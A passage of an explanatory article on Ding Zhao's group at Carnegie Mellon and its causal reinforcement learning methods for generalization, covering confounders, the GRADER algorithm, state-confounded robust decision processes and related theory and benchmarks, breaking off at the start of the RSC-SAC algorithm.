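# Ding Zhao's research on causal reasoning for robust and generalizable learning

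## Why does Ding Zhao's group build causes and effects into learning?

Ding Zhao is an associate professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, where he directs the Safe AI Lab. His doctoral work at the University of Michigan was on evaluating automated vehicles, and from 2021 to 2026 the US National Science Foundation funded him to develop ways of testing AI in settings where failures are dangerous. According to the award summary on CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, a system fit for the road must fail extremely rarely, so ordinary test driving yields almost no failures to study. A car that learns from everyday traffic also rarely encounters the situations in which mistakes are most dangerous, yet it has to handle them, so work on rare failures leads naturally to work on generalization. Zhao's profile at the CMU Robotics Institute gives his aim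 as trustworthy AI that is robust, safe and generalizable, as well as explainable, verifiable and human-centric. The lab's website lists the "capability to generalize to unseen environments" first among its research projects.

Zhao and collaborators including Wenhao Ding, Haohong Lin and Laixi Shi have developed learning methods that represent causes and effects explicitly. They hope that agents trained this way will keep working when conditions change.

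### Day, night and traffic

Most of these methods belong to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. At each step the agent observes a state (for a car, its speed, the vehicles around it and the traffic light), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Some agents also learn a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Researchers usually describe this setup as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent is given a goal state and earns reward for reaching it. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recorded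 data, without new trials.

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023), with Wenhao Ding as joint first author and Zhao as last author, uses a driving example to illustrate what can go wrong. A self-driving car usually meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Daylight and traffic do not cause each other. Both depend on the sun and daily human activity, which the agent typically does not observe. During training, the agent can still memorize the pairing and learn to drive in the dark as though the road were clear. If a special event then fills the streets at night, the policy faces a combination it has never practised.

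The link between brightness and traffic is a spurious correlation, meaning that the two are statistically linked but neither causes the other. A common cause that produces such a link, here the sun and human activity taken together, is called a confounder. The busy night is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) write this for a prediction task as P(X, Y | source) ≠ P(X, Y | target), where X is the input and Y the quantity to predict. A test is "in distribution" if its conditions match those of training and "out of distribution" if they differ.

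A causal graph of the example has arrows from the confounder C to brightness and to traffic, and none between brightness and traffic. A structural causal model adds a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and some noise: brightness = f(C, noise) and traffic = g(C, noise). It also specifies a probability distribution for C and for the noise.

Unlike a table of correlations, such a model can predict the effect of an intervention, which means setting a variable instead of observing its value. Suppose half of all hours are light, and traffic is heavy in 90% of the light hours and 10% of the dark ones. Someone who observes a bright road should expect heavy traffic with probability 0.9. Floodlighting the road around the clock makes it bright at every hour but doesn't change anyone's travel plans, so the probability of heavy traffic on a bright road falls to 0.5, the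 average over day and night. Causal theorists write the probability under intervention as P(heavy | do(bright)) to distinguish it from P(heavy | bright). The two differ here only because of the confounder, time of day.

### The argument

The reasoning behind the group's work runs as follows.

1. An agent in training gains from any correlation that helps it earn reward, whatever produced the correlation.
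2. Correlations that arise from circumstances, such as people's daily schedules, break when the circumstances change.
3. The mechanisms by which causes produce effects tend to stay the same across such changes.
4. An agent that represents the mechanisms should therefore transfer better than one that has absorbed the correlations.

Ding and colleagues argue for the first two steps directly. The claim that mechanisms persist is older and comes from outside the group. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, trace it to the idea that a causal system consists of separate modules, so intervening on one leaves the others unchanged. If so, the distribution of a variable given all its direct causes should stay the same when anything else in the system changes. In the driving example, the special event changes C but not the function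 g that turns human activity into traffic.

The group applies this argument in its GRADER method, which estimates a causal graph while learning to reach goals, and in its robust state-confounded decision processes, which train a policy against the worst plausible distribution of the hidden cause.

All of this appears in co-authored papers, so the argument is best credited to Zhao and his co-authors together. The pages that describe Zhao's own aims (the award summary, the university profile and the lab's website) contain no causal argument. The lab describes his course *Trustworthy AI* as focused on "safe and generalizable AI", and the closest topic to causality on its site is Lin's research on the causal reasoning of foundation models.

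### Where causality sits in the 2022 survey

A year before the driving example, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) described the group's outlook more broadly in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, again with Zhao as last author. They split trustworthiness into robustness, safety and generalizability, and gave each its own mathematical problem.

Robustness is a max-min problem. The observed state, action, transitions or reward may vary within a stated set, and the best policy is the one with the highest return in the worst case. Safety is a constrained problem in which the agent maximizes reward while keeping its accumulated cost under a limit. This is hard because "tempting" policies earn more than the best safe policy but break the limit. Generalizability concerns a family of environments that differ in context, such as the friction of the ground or the colour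 of an object. The agent trains on one distribution of contexts and is judged by its performance on another. For a self-driving car, robustness means driving well even if someone tampers with the camera, safety means not crashing even while it learns, and generalizability means coping with a new city or season.

The busy night is a generalization problem under this scheme because the contexts differ between training and use. Ding and colleagues instead treat it as a robustness problem and consider the worst case over the hidden cause. These views are compatible because Xu and colleagues hold that the categories overlap, and that a policy that generalizes to unseen scenarios is in some settings the same as one that is robust to uncertain dynamics.

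The survey discusses causality in only one paragraph, in its section on generalizability. That section covers seven families of method, including randomizing the simulator's physics and lighting, ordering the training environments by difficulty, and learning to adapt quickly during use. The paragraph on causality distinguishes explicit methods, which estimate a causal graph (GRADER is one), from implicit ones, which are designed to find features that stay the same across environments with a shared causal structure. Causality does not appear in the outlook's four questions or the ten closing takeaways. The note on contributions credits Peide Huang with most of the generalization section and Wenhao Ding with parts of it; Zhao and Bo Li wrote the introduction, the conclusion and parts of the outlook, and revised the whole. The group's 2022 survey thus presents causal structure as one tool among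 several, and calling it the key would require further support.

### Must a robust agent know causes?

Zhao's group argues that causal knowledge helps an agent transfer what it has learned. The strongest theoretical support comes from outside the group, in a result that goes in the other direction. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that adapts well to enough shifts must have learned at least an approximate causal model.

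In their setting, an agent observes some variables of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. Shifts are local interventions, which change the value of one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing it, adding a constant to it or flipping it from true to false. A mixture applies several such interventions at random with given probabilities.

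Richens and Everitt show that if the agent has an optimal policy for every such mixture, those policies alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the joint probability distribution over every variable that affects the utility. Their proof uses an algorithm that checks the agent's policy under one mixture after another to find the points where the best decision switches. At such a point, two decisions have the same expected utility, which gives an equation in the environment's probabilities, and enough of these equations determine the whole model. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly wrong. The error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse for approximate models, showing that a nearly correct causal model is enough to find low-regret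 policies.

They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor cannot retrain there by making random decisions and watching what happens. To judge patients' risks well from the first day after a wide range of such moves, the doctor has to know how treatments act on diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The conditions matter a good deal for what the theorem can do for Zhao's group:

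- The agent must cope with all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, including variables it does not observe.
- The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, since coping with unknown shifts is harder and requires at least as much knowledge.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment's variables are distributed. The proof also sets aside a negligible set of finely tuned environments in which some variable has no effect on expected utility.
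- The agent's decision must not influence the environment on its way to the utility.

The last condition holds for classification and regression but fails for Markov decision processes, in which each action helps determine the next state, so the theorem as proved in 2024 does not cover driving or robotic manipulation. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to this case, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, addresses it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a way to make sequential decisions when the agent sees only part of the state. It models shifts as interventions on a causal model and has the agent maintain a joint belief about the current state and which shift has taken place. The value function over that belief remains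 piecewise linear and convex, a property standard planning algorithms rely on.

Even a fully extended theorem would not fully justify the group's programme. The theorem holds for any agent, so a large network with no causal graph in its design could satisfy it by acquiring the equivalent knowledge in training, and the proof gives no reason to prefer an explicit graph. An agent may also be unable to get the causal knowledge it needs. Richens and Everitt point out that data on two correlated variables generally do not show which one causes the other, and an agent trained only on such data cannot reach the robustness the theorem describes by any method.

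### A test on real data

If causal mechanisms persist, a predictor that uses only the causes of its target should stay more accurate in new settings than one that uses all available features. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 classification tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was divided into domains. The income task used regions of the United States, with New England held out for testing, and the unemployment task used levels of education.

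Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort the features of each task. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the target, and the target is unlikely to influence them. The "arguably causal" set includes these features, along with plausible causes and features that have a two-way relationship with the target. "Anti-causal" features are effects of the target. Four of the 23 features for income counted as causal: age, gender, race and place of birth. Education and occupation were only arguably causal, because income also affects access to them. The researchers then trained about 42,000 models, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and special causal methods, and chose among them by accuracy on validation data from the training domains.

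| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| All features against causal features, accuracy in and out of domain | All features best in 16 of 16 tasks, up to error bars |
| Loss of accuracy in the new domain | Significantly smaller with all features in 7 of 16 tasks |
| Models restricted to causal features | Little better than always guessing the commoner answer in 7 of 16 tasks |
| Anti-causal features added to the causal ones | Better accuracy out of domain in 5 of 5 tasks |
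| Special causal methods against standard models on arguably causal features | No improvement in 8 of 8 tasks |

Hospital mortality was the only task in which accuracy fell less with causal features than with all features, and there the model predicted the majority outcome, which left little accuracy to lose. A further 468,000 models were used for robustness checks, such as dropping one feature at a time in case some features had been sorted wrongly. The conclusion held with one exception, which doesn't support causal selection either. In a dataset on students' answers, removing the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a causal feature, improved accuracy in new domains.

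### How both results can be true

Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory. It guarantees that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error over interventions of any size, provided that the features include every direct cause of the target and the new domain differs by interventions on the features. Under a mild shift, another predictor can do much better, and in Nastl and Hardt's synthetic experiments the causal features did better only when the shift was strong. Richens and Everitt likewise require competence under every mixture of interventions. Moving from the rest of the country to New England is only one shift, and probably a mild one.

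Knowing causes is also different from using only causes. In Richens and Everitt's illustration of a prediction task, the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. An agent with the right causal model would use the symptoms and could identify which changes make them misleading. Nastl and Hardt's main comparison tests a cruder rule that would discard the symptoms. This difference does not refute their result, because the causal algorithms they tried could find subtler representations and did no better for it.

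In two replies from 2025, researchers looked for the explanation in the data. Machlanski and colleagues took three of the datasets with the largest gaps and checked how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. It changed most for many of the features classified as causal, including race and place of birth in the income data, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. They infer that the classification was wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders. They then built an artificial dataset in which the weight of the non-causal features could reverse its sign between training and test. The model with all features did better when the sign stayed the same, and the causal model did better when it reversed. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but its setup made this result almost inevitable. The criticism of the classification also helps practitioners less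 than it seems to, because someone about to deploy a model in an unseen place cannot check beforehand which features will be stable there.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute failures to generalize across domains to hidden confounders. When an unobserved variable influences both the features and the target, and its distribution differs between domains, every observable relationship can shift at once. The only stable relationship is conditional on the unobserved variable. In their demonstration, the target rises with the feature within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope, and methods designed to find invariant relationships make the same error. Adding summary statistics of each domain recovers the correct direction, and adding a feature that carries information about the hidden variable helps further. On this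 account, extra features improve generalization because they stand in for missing causes.

That matters more for Zhao's group than the benchmark result, since the driving example is about hidden confounders. Reddy and colleagues recommend exploiting whatever correlates with the hidden cause, whereas Ding and colleagues want a policy that does not rely on such correlates. Which advice is better depends on whether the correlate still tracks the hidden cause after the shift. Brightness tracks human activity on most nights, but not on the night of the special event. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) make the related point that a benchmark suits causal methods when its spurious correlations reverse, or weaken enough, outside the training distribution.

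Ignoring a correlate can also do more harm in tabular prediction than in control. In a table of patients, the target is unobserved, and a symptom may be the best evidence of it. In the driving example, the car observes the traffic directly, and in Ding and colleagues' formulation the reward depends only on the observed state and the action, so a policy loses very little by ignoring brightness when it judges how crowded the road is. The tabular results are therefore weaker evidence against causal methods in control than against causal feature selection in prediction.

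## How can an agent learn what causes what while learning to reach goals?

An agent that plans with a causal graph first has to obtain one. If it gathers data by acting at random, it may never see the events that show how the important variables are connected, yet it needs some idea of those connections to act better than at random. *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRADER, a method that alternates between learning the graph and training the policy so that both improve together. Zhao is the last of the paper's four authors.

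GRADER works on goal-conditioned tasks with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Generalization here means reaching test goals drawn from a different distribution than the training goals.

### Assuming the goal was reached

Reinforcement learning is usually a search for actions that will reach a goal. Ding and colleagues instead assume that the agent reached the goal and ask which actions it took. Control then becomes a statistical fitting problem, in which they maximize the probability of the trajectory τ (the recorded sequence of states and actions) given s*, the fact that it ended at the goal. Earlier researchers reversed the problem in the same way but treated the actions as the unknown, or latent, variable, whereas in GRADER the latent variable is the causal graph G.

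The probability of a trajectory is now an average over all possible graphs, which is too large a sum to compute for any but the smallest problems. Ding and colleagues therefore maximize a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

log p(τ | s*) ≥ E_q[log p(τ | G, s*)] − KL(q(G | τ) ‖ p(G))

Here p(G) is the prior, which expresses what the agent assumes about graphs before it sees any data, and q(G | τ) is its estimate afterwards. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second distribution has moved from the first. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Splitting the trajectory into time steps, and dropping constants, gives the training objective:

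J = E_q Σₜ [log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, G) + log π(aₜ | sₜ, s*, G)] − KL(q(G | τ) ‖ p(G))

The first term is high when the transition model gives high probability to the states that actually followed. The second is high when the policy π favours the actions that led to the goal, and the third penalizes graphs that are unlikely under the prior. The derivation assumes that every trajectory reaches the goal. In practice, the algorithm also keeps failed trajectories, which are just as informative about what each action does.

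### A graph with two layers

GRADER's graph covers a single time step. The first layer holds the current state and action variables, and the second holds the next state's variables. Every arrow runs from the first layer to the second, so with M state variables and N action variables there are M(M + N) possible arrows. The direction of each arrow is known because the future cannot cause the past. This removes the difficulty that Richens and Everitt raised about correlated variables whose causal order is unknown.

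The design leaves out arrows between variables at the same moment. This should do little harm for new goals. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent can generalize to new tasks without knowing how simultaneous variables affect each other, but it needs that knowledge to generalize to new domains.

The two layers also make the divergence term simple. Suppose the prior gives each arrow the same independent probability ε, at most one half, and the agent commits to a single graph. Each included arrow then adds −log ε to the term, and each omitted arrow adds −log(1 − ε). Up to a constant, the total is the number of arrows times log((1 − ε)/ε). If ε is 0.1, an extra arrow increases the term by log 9, or about 2.2, so it is worth including only if it raises the log-probability of the data by more than that. If ε is 0.5, an extra arrow doesn't change the term, and the preference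 for sparse graphs disappears.

### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The agent draws a training goal and plans. It makes up random action sequences (100 in the key-and-door task, 1,000 in the driving task), runs each through the transition model, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. It plans again after every step.
2. It stores each state, action and next state in a buffer.
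3. It tests every first-layer variable against every second-layer variable for statistical independence, and draws an arrow wherever independence looks implausible (a p-value below 0.01).
4. It refits the transition model, which has a separate small neural network for each next-state variable. Each network receives only the direct causes of its variable, according to the current graph.

The agent chooses actions by planning with the model, without a separate policy network. A better graph should give a better model and therefore better plans. With better plans, the agent should collect data closer to the goal, which should improve the graph further.

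Step 3 follows the derivation only loosely, because its tests do not maximize the lower bound. They use a p-value threshold in place of the penalty for each arrow. Ding and colleagues use the same symbol for the threshold and the penalty, which may be why they write in the main text that a larger threshold gives a sparser graph, while the procedure in their appendix gives a denser one. The appendix is right, because a larger threshold makes it easier to reject independence and so adds arrows.

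A more serious weakness is that the test for discrete variables, as described in the appendix, compares two variables at a time without holding the others fixed. The agent chooses its actions, but the current state results from earlier steps, so two current variables can be correlated. If only one of them affects the next state, a pairwise test may still draw arrows from both. Holding the other current variables fixed would avoid this.

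### The key and the door

In the Unlock environment an agent on a small grid has to fetch a key and open a door within 15 steps. It has six actions: four moves, picking up the key and opening the door. The state consists of the agent's position, the key's position and whether the door is open. Ignoring walls, the rules give this graph:

| Next-state variable | Direct causes |
|---|---|
| Agent's position | Move, agent's position |
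| Key's position | Pick up, agent's position, key's position |
| Door's status | Open, agent's position, key's position, door's status |

That makes nine arrows out of a possible 18 (three kinds of action and three state variables could each affect three next-state variables). The agent most needs the arrow from the key to the door.

Suppose the key is two moves away and the door is three moves beyond it. The shortest solution takes seven actions, and an agent choosing uniformly among six actions has a 1/6⁷ chance of producing it, or about one in 280,000. Longer routes also work, which raises the odds, but success remains rare. Suppose the door never opened in a buffer of 10,000 steps. The independence test compares how often each combination of values occurred with how often it would occur if the variables were unrelated. Since the door has only one value in the data, the two counts agree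 exactly, whether or not the agent held the key. The test statistic is therefore zero, and the graph gets no arrow from the key to the door. The refitted model then predicts a closed door whatever the agent does, so every plan appears to fail.

GRADER has the same problem at first. Its algorithm has no reward for exploring, so the first few openings depend on chance, helped by random actions mixed into its plans. After that, the arrow can appear in the graph, the planner starts to include fetching the key in its plans, and successes fill the buffer. Ding and colleagues tested how much this planned behaviour matters by comparing GRADER with a version that learns its graph only from random behaviour. That version succeeded in 13.8% of trials when training and test goals had the same distribution, compared with 64.2% for GRADER. In a block-stacking task with no long chain of preconditions, random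 data was enough to recover the true graph.

### What the guarantees cover

Ding and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the one true graph under these conditions:

- The state and action split into separate, meaningful variables.
- The agent observes every common cause of the variables it observes.
- Statistical independence in the data matches the absence of a connection in the graph.
- The independence tests never err.
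- The agent's behaviour covers the states needed to reveal every arrow.

The key-and-door example shows how demanding the last condition is. The second excludes hidden confounders altogether.

Another result limits how much an imperfect transition model can hurt planning. If the model's error is at most ε (measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state), the resulting policy's value falls short of the best possible by at most εγ/(1 − γ)². The discount factor γ sets how much value a reward loses for each step of delay, and all the experiments used 0.99. With an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 0.99/0.0001 = 99. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound would still allow the agent to lose nearly all of it. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the model's error would have to be about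 0.001.

The theorem for the whole loop has a stricter condition. The probability of the rarest training goal must exceed εγ/(1 − γ), which is 0.99 for the same numbers, so there could be only one goal. Ten equally likely goals would require an error of about 0.001 or less. The proof also assumes that the best policy reaches the goal in a single step, which is impossible for an agent that has to fetch a key first. Even if these conditions held, the bound would allow the learned graph to have one fewer wrong arrow than there are state variables. That is two wrong arrows for the key-and-door graph, so the graph could be missing the arrow from the key to the door and still satisfy the bound.

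These results concern how well the agent fits and exploits its training conditions. None of them involves the test goals, so the argument that it generalizes depends on the experiments.

### Nine tasks

Because common benchmarks do not require causal reasoning, Ding and colleagues designed three environments. In Stack, the agent builds a pile of objects with specified shapes and colours. Unlock is the key-and-door task. In Crash, the agent controls a pedestrian and three cars and tries to make an automated vehicle hit the pedestrian. The vehicle brakes for any obstacle it detects, so the agent has to block its view with another car. Crash is similar to Zhao's earlier work on finding rare failures of automated vehicles.

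Each environment has three settings. In the first (I), training and test goals have the same distribution. In the second (S), training contains a spurious correlation that does not hold in testing: each shape always has the same colour, the key and the door are always in the same row, or the vehicle and the pedestrian always start the same distance apart. The third (C) tests new combinations. The agent trains with at most two objects and is tested with up to five, or trains with one door or one pedestrian and is tested with two.

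The six baselines include PETS, which plans with an ensemble of transition models but no causal graph; TICSA, which learns a graph and a transition model together by gradient descent; and ICIL, which looks for features that stay the same across several environments. The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns show versions of GRADER, one whose graph has every possible arrow and one whose graph is learned from random behaviour.

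| Task | Best baseline | GRADER | Every arrow | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-I | 97.2 (PETS) | 95.6 | 92.9 | 96.8 |
| Stack-S | 88.8 (TICSA) | 97.6 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Stack-C | 76.2 (TICSA) | 93.7 | 75.7 | 81.4 |
| Unlock-I | 67.1 (ICIL) | 64.2 | 63.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlock-S | 33.6 (TICSA) | 61.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 |
| Unlock-C | 53.6 (ICIL) | 82.1 | 53.7 | 11.7 |
| Crash-I | 68.9 (TICSA) | 91.5 | 69.8 | 13.1 |
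| Crash-S | 56.8 (TICSA) | 84.3 | 52.6 | 30.2 |
| Crash-C | 37.1 (PETS) | 84.7 | 42.0 | 14.9 |

GRADER outperforms the baselines in all six tasks with changed goals, often by a wide margin. Ding and colleagues write that it does best everywhere except Stack-I, but their table also shows ICIL ahead on Unlock-I (67.1 ± 11.6 against GRADER's 64.2 ± 9.1), though that difference is well within the variation between runs. More surprisingly, GRADER did better with two doors (82.1) than with one (64.2), so the C setting is not simply a harder version of the I setting.

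The most informative comparison is between GRADER and a version whose graph has every arrow, so that each network receives all the variables. The planner and the kind of networks are the same. On Unlock-I, which matches the training conditions, the two tie. When the key and the door no longer share a row, GRADER barely changes, while the other version drops from 63.8 to 18.3. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant inputs, which add noise and let the networks rely on the spurious correlation. In Crash, GRADER leads by about 22 points even without a change of goals, and by 32 and 43 points in the other two settings.

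In another experiment on Unlock-S, Ding and colleagues held the graph fixed at several stages between their best graph and the one with every arrow. Reward fell as the graph became less accurate. This experiment measures the harm from extra arrows, and the random-data version shows the harm that missing arrows can cause.

Having the right graph does not guarantee success. The baseline ICIN had access to the true graph and learned its policy by imitating an expert, but scored only 32.7 on Unlock-S. GRADER's advantage therefore depends on planning with a transition model that includes the graph, as well as on the graph itself.

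### Recovering known graphs

An existing benchmark, Chemistry, tests the learned graphs more directly. The agent changes the colours of ten nodes, and a hidden causal graph determines how each change spreads to the others. Across four types of graph, GRADER's estimate differed from the true graph by 2.4 to 7.0 arrows on average, compared with 11.0 to 15.4 for a version that learned the graph by gradient descent. When the goals did not change, GRADER also had the highest success rate at matching target colours for all four types, ranging from 59.1% to 85.5%.

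When the goals changed, GRADER scored highest on three of the four graph types and slightly below ICIL and TICSA on the fourth, a "collider" graph (95.8 against 97.0 and 96.6). Those tests used five nodes instead of ten, so the higher scores don't mean that changing the goals made the task easier. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) reports that its own method recovered three Chemistry graphs better overall, though GRADER did better on the densest one.

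### Many variables and changing connections

Ding and colleagues say the main limitation is scale. The number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, which is manageable for a key and a door but not for the pixels of a camera image. GRADER also needs a person or another system to turn raw observations into meaningful variables. The experiments avoided this by giving the agent the true state. Ding and colleagues also warn that a flawed graph could lead to risky actions, and advise users to check it against what they know about the task.

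They also assume that one graph holds at every time step. Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) object in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that causal dynamics methods of this kind overlook connections that exist only in some contexts. For example, pushing a door opens it only when it is unlocked. GRADER can represent this with arrows from both the push and the lock, leaving the network to learn when the push matters. But the network still receives the push as an input when it is irrelevant, and noise in that input can make its prediction less accurate.

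*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhiyu Zhao, Haoxuan Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a version of Chemistry whose causal graph depends on the state. The agent learns several graphs and a rule for switching between them. Unlike GRADER's agent, it earns a reward for experimenting where it is unsure about an arrow in a graph. With two nodes corrupted by noise, it predicted unfamiliar states with 63.2% accuracy in one setting, compared with 37.9% for GRADER. With six corrupted nodes, the gap was much smaller, at 50.0% compared with 45.7%.

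### When the goal object changes

Wang, Zhao and colleagues make a broader criticism in *DSAP*, an AAAI 2026 paper (this Zhao is Kaiyan Zhao of Wuhan University). They write that existing causal methods, such as GRADER, often struggle when the goal object or the meaning of the task changes considerably. Their only citation for this is a paper on multi-agent communication by an overlapping group of authors, so the support has to come from their own experiments.

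The researchers suspect that a hidden factor, such as an object's shape, affects both the state and the goal. Their method keeps GRADER's two-layer graph but learns it by gradient descent. It also uses the graph to remove task-irrelevant variables from the state, and gives the graph to the policy as an input. In both uses, the agent averages over several sampled graphs.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on simulated robot tasks. In the first three rows, the test replaced a cube with a sphere, increased a table's friction, or added an immovable block and changed the shapes and colours of the others. The last three rows are other tasks for the same robot. The figures are success rates in percent.

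| Task | GRADER | DSAP |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 88.9 | 94.6 |
| Wipe | 81.6 | 96.9 |
| Stack | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| Reach | 83.6 | 92.8 |
| Pick | 65.5 | 91.8 |
| Match | 51.6 | 85.4 |

The criticism fits the last two rows best. With a changed object, GRADER still succeeded in more than 80% of trials, and its deficits on Lift and Stack are smaller than the variation between runs. Changing the friction differs from the changes in GRADER's original tests because it alters what an action does as well as which goal the agent should reach.

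The two groups disagree about how to find the graph. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, independence tests clearly beat gradient descent, which they say needs more data than an agent has early in training. Wang and colleagues found gradient descent slightly better in Chemistry, where both approaches were at least 97% accurate, and much better on the robot (93.7% against 82.3%). They think it did better on the robot because neural networks detect relationships that the tests miss. Both groups agree that the graph should be right. When Wang and colleagues trained their own method with a deliberately wrong graph, its success on Wipe fell from 96.9% to 75.6%, below GRADER's.

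## How can an agent avoid relying on correlations produced by hidden causes?

GRADER's guarantee assumes there are no hidden common causes, so it does not cover the busy night. In *Seeing is not Believing*, the 2023 paper with the driving example, Ding and colleagues drop this assumption. They let a hidden cause affect several parts of the state at once and look for a policy that still works when the hidden cause changes.

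An agent that chooses its own actions can learn their effects without confounding, because no hidden variable determines which actions it takes. But the car cannot control the sun or the city's timetable, so with more training it only sees the same correlation again.

### Why a uniform ball fits badly

Researchers usually prepare a policy for changed conditions with a robust Markov decision process. They start from the transition probabilities P⁰ in training and allow for every alternative within a distance σ:

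U^σ(P⁰) = {P : ρ(P(· | s, a), P⁰(· | s, a)) ≤ σ for every state s and action a}

ρ measures the distance between two distributions. The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected total reward over this set. The set is a ball with the same radius for every state and action, and the distance does not depend on what the states mean.

Ding and colleagues argue that no radius works well for a ball around the training distribution. For example, the next stretch of road in training might be bright and busy half of the time, and dark and quiet the other half. If half of the dark roads in a new city are busy, a quarter of the probability moves from "dark and quiet" to "dark and busy". The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.25, so a smaller ball excludes the new city. But a ball of radius 0.25 also contains every other way of moving a quarter of the probability, including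 one in which a stationary lorry appears just ahead a quarter of the time, and a policy trained for that would barely move.

### Varying the hidden cause instead

A state-confounded Markov decision process adds a hidden confounder cₜ at every step. Each variable i of the next state depends on it, as well as on the current state and action:

cₜ ~ Pᶜₜ,  sⁱₜ₊₁ ~ Pⁱₜ(· | sₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

In the driving example, the same cₜ enters the equations for brightness and for traffic. It does not enter the reward.

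The robust version keeps these equations and varies only the distribution of the confounder, within a radius σ of its training distribution Pᶜ. The robust value of a policy π from step t onwards is

Ṽₜ^{π,σ}(s) = inf over P in U^σ(Pᶜ) of E[rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) + … + r_T(s_T, a_T) | sₜ = s]

where "inf" means the lowest value over the set, the actions come from π and the confounders come from P. Ding and colleagues prove that some policy maximizes this value for every state and step at once.

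The worst case is now limited to states that some value of the hidden cause can produce, a mathematical constraint that expresses the claim that mechanisms persist. For example, a festival can fill the streets at night, but it doesn't make lorries appear from nowhere.

Its usefulness depends on what the confounder includes. If cₜ were only the hour of the day, changing its distribution would change how often it is night, but every night would still be quiet. The set includes busy nights only if human activity can vary separately from daylight. The driving example also fits the definition loosely, because darkness lasts for a whole trip but the process draws a new confounder at each step.

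The process is one of a wider family of Markov decision processes with unobserved confounders, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in general form. In that family, a hidden variable may also influence the action and the reward. This matters most for recorded data, where someone else chose the actions. BECAUSE, a later method from Zhao's group, treats confounders more broadly for that setting.

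### What Theorem 2 proves

Theorem 2 compares the two kinds of robustness over T ≥ 2 steps, with a binary confounder and distances measured in total variation. For any confounder radius 1/2 < σ₂ ≤ 1, there are problems where the optimal policy of the ordinary robust process, whatever its radius σ₁, has a value at least T/8 lower than that of the state-confounded process's optimal policy. Both values are worst cases over the confounder. The reward is at most 1 per step, so this gap is at least an eighth of the largest possible total.

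The proof uses a problem with four states. The agent starts in a state with reward 1, and only its first action matters because it then stays in the state that action leads to.

| First action | Confounder 0 (always, in training) | Confounder 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reward 1 at every later step | Reward 0 |
| 1 | Reward 0 | Reward 1 at every later step |

In training, action 0 is better. The worst case within the ordinary ball moves some probability to the worst state after either action, so action 0 remains better at every radius below 1. (At radius 1 all policies tie, and the proof uses the one that takes action 0.) If the confounder becomes 1 with probability σ₂, always taking action 0 has an expected return of 1 + (T − 1)(1 − σ₂). Choosing between the actions with equal probability has an expected return of 1 + (T − 1)/2, regardless of the confounder's value. With 100 steps and σ₂ = 0.75,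 the expected return is 25.75 for always taking action 0 and 50.5 for choosing at random.

The published proof has a gap, but a small change closes it. In the example, the loss is (T − 1)(σ₂ − 1/2). For 100 steps and σ₂ = 0.6, this is 9.9, less than the stated 12.5. The proof uses a distribution in which the confounder is 1 three quarters of the time, which is too far from the training distribution for a radius of 0.6. If the confounder is 1 a quarter of the time in training, the argument works for every radius above 1/2.

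The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are. In the example, the robust agent also does worse if nothing changes after training, since tossing a coin earns 50.5 on average and action 0 earns 100.

### Swapping one variable

Computing the robust policy exactly requires the hidden cause's distribution and its effects. An agent has access to neither, so Ding and colleagues approximate both with an algorithm called RSC-SAC. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of each action's value and gives the policy a bonus for staying somewhat random.

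1. The agent acts and stores each state, action, reward and next state.
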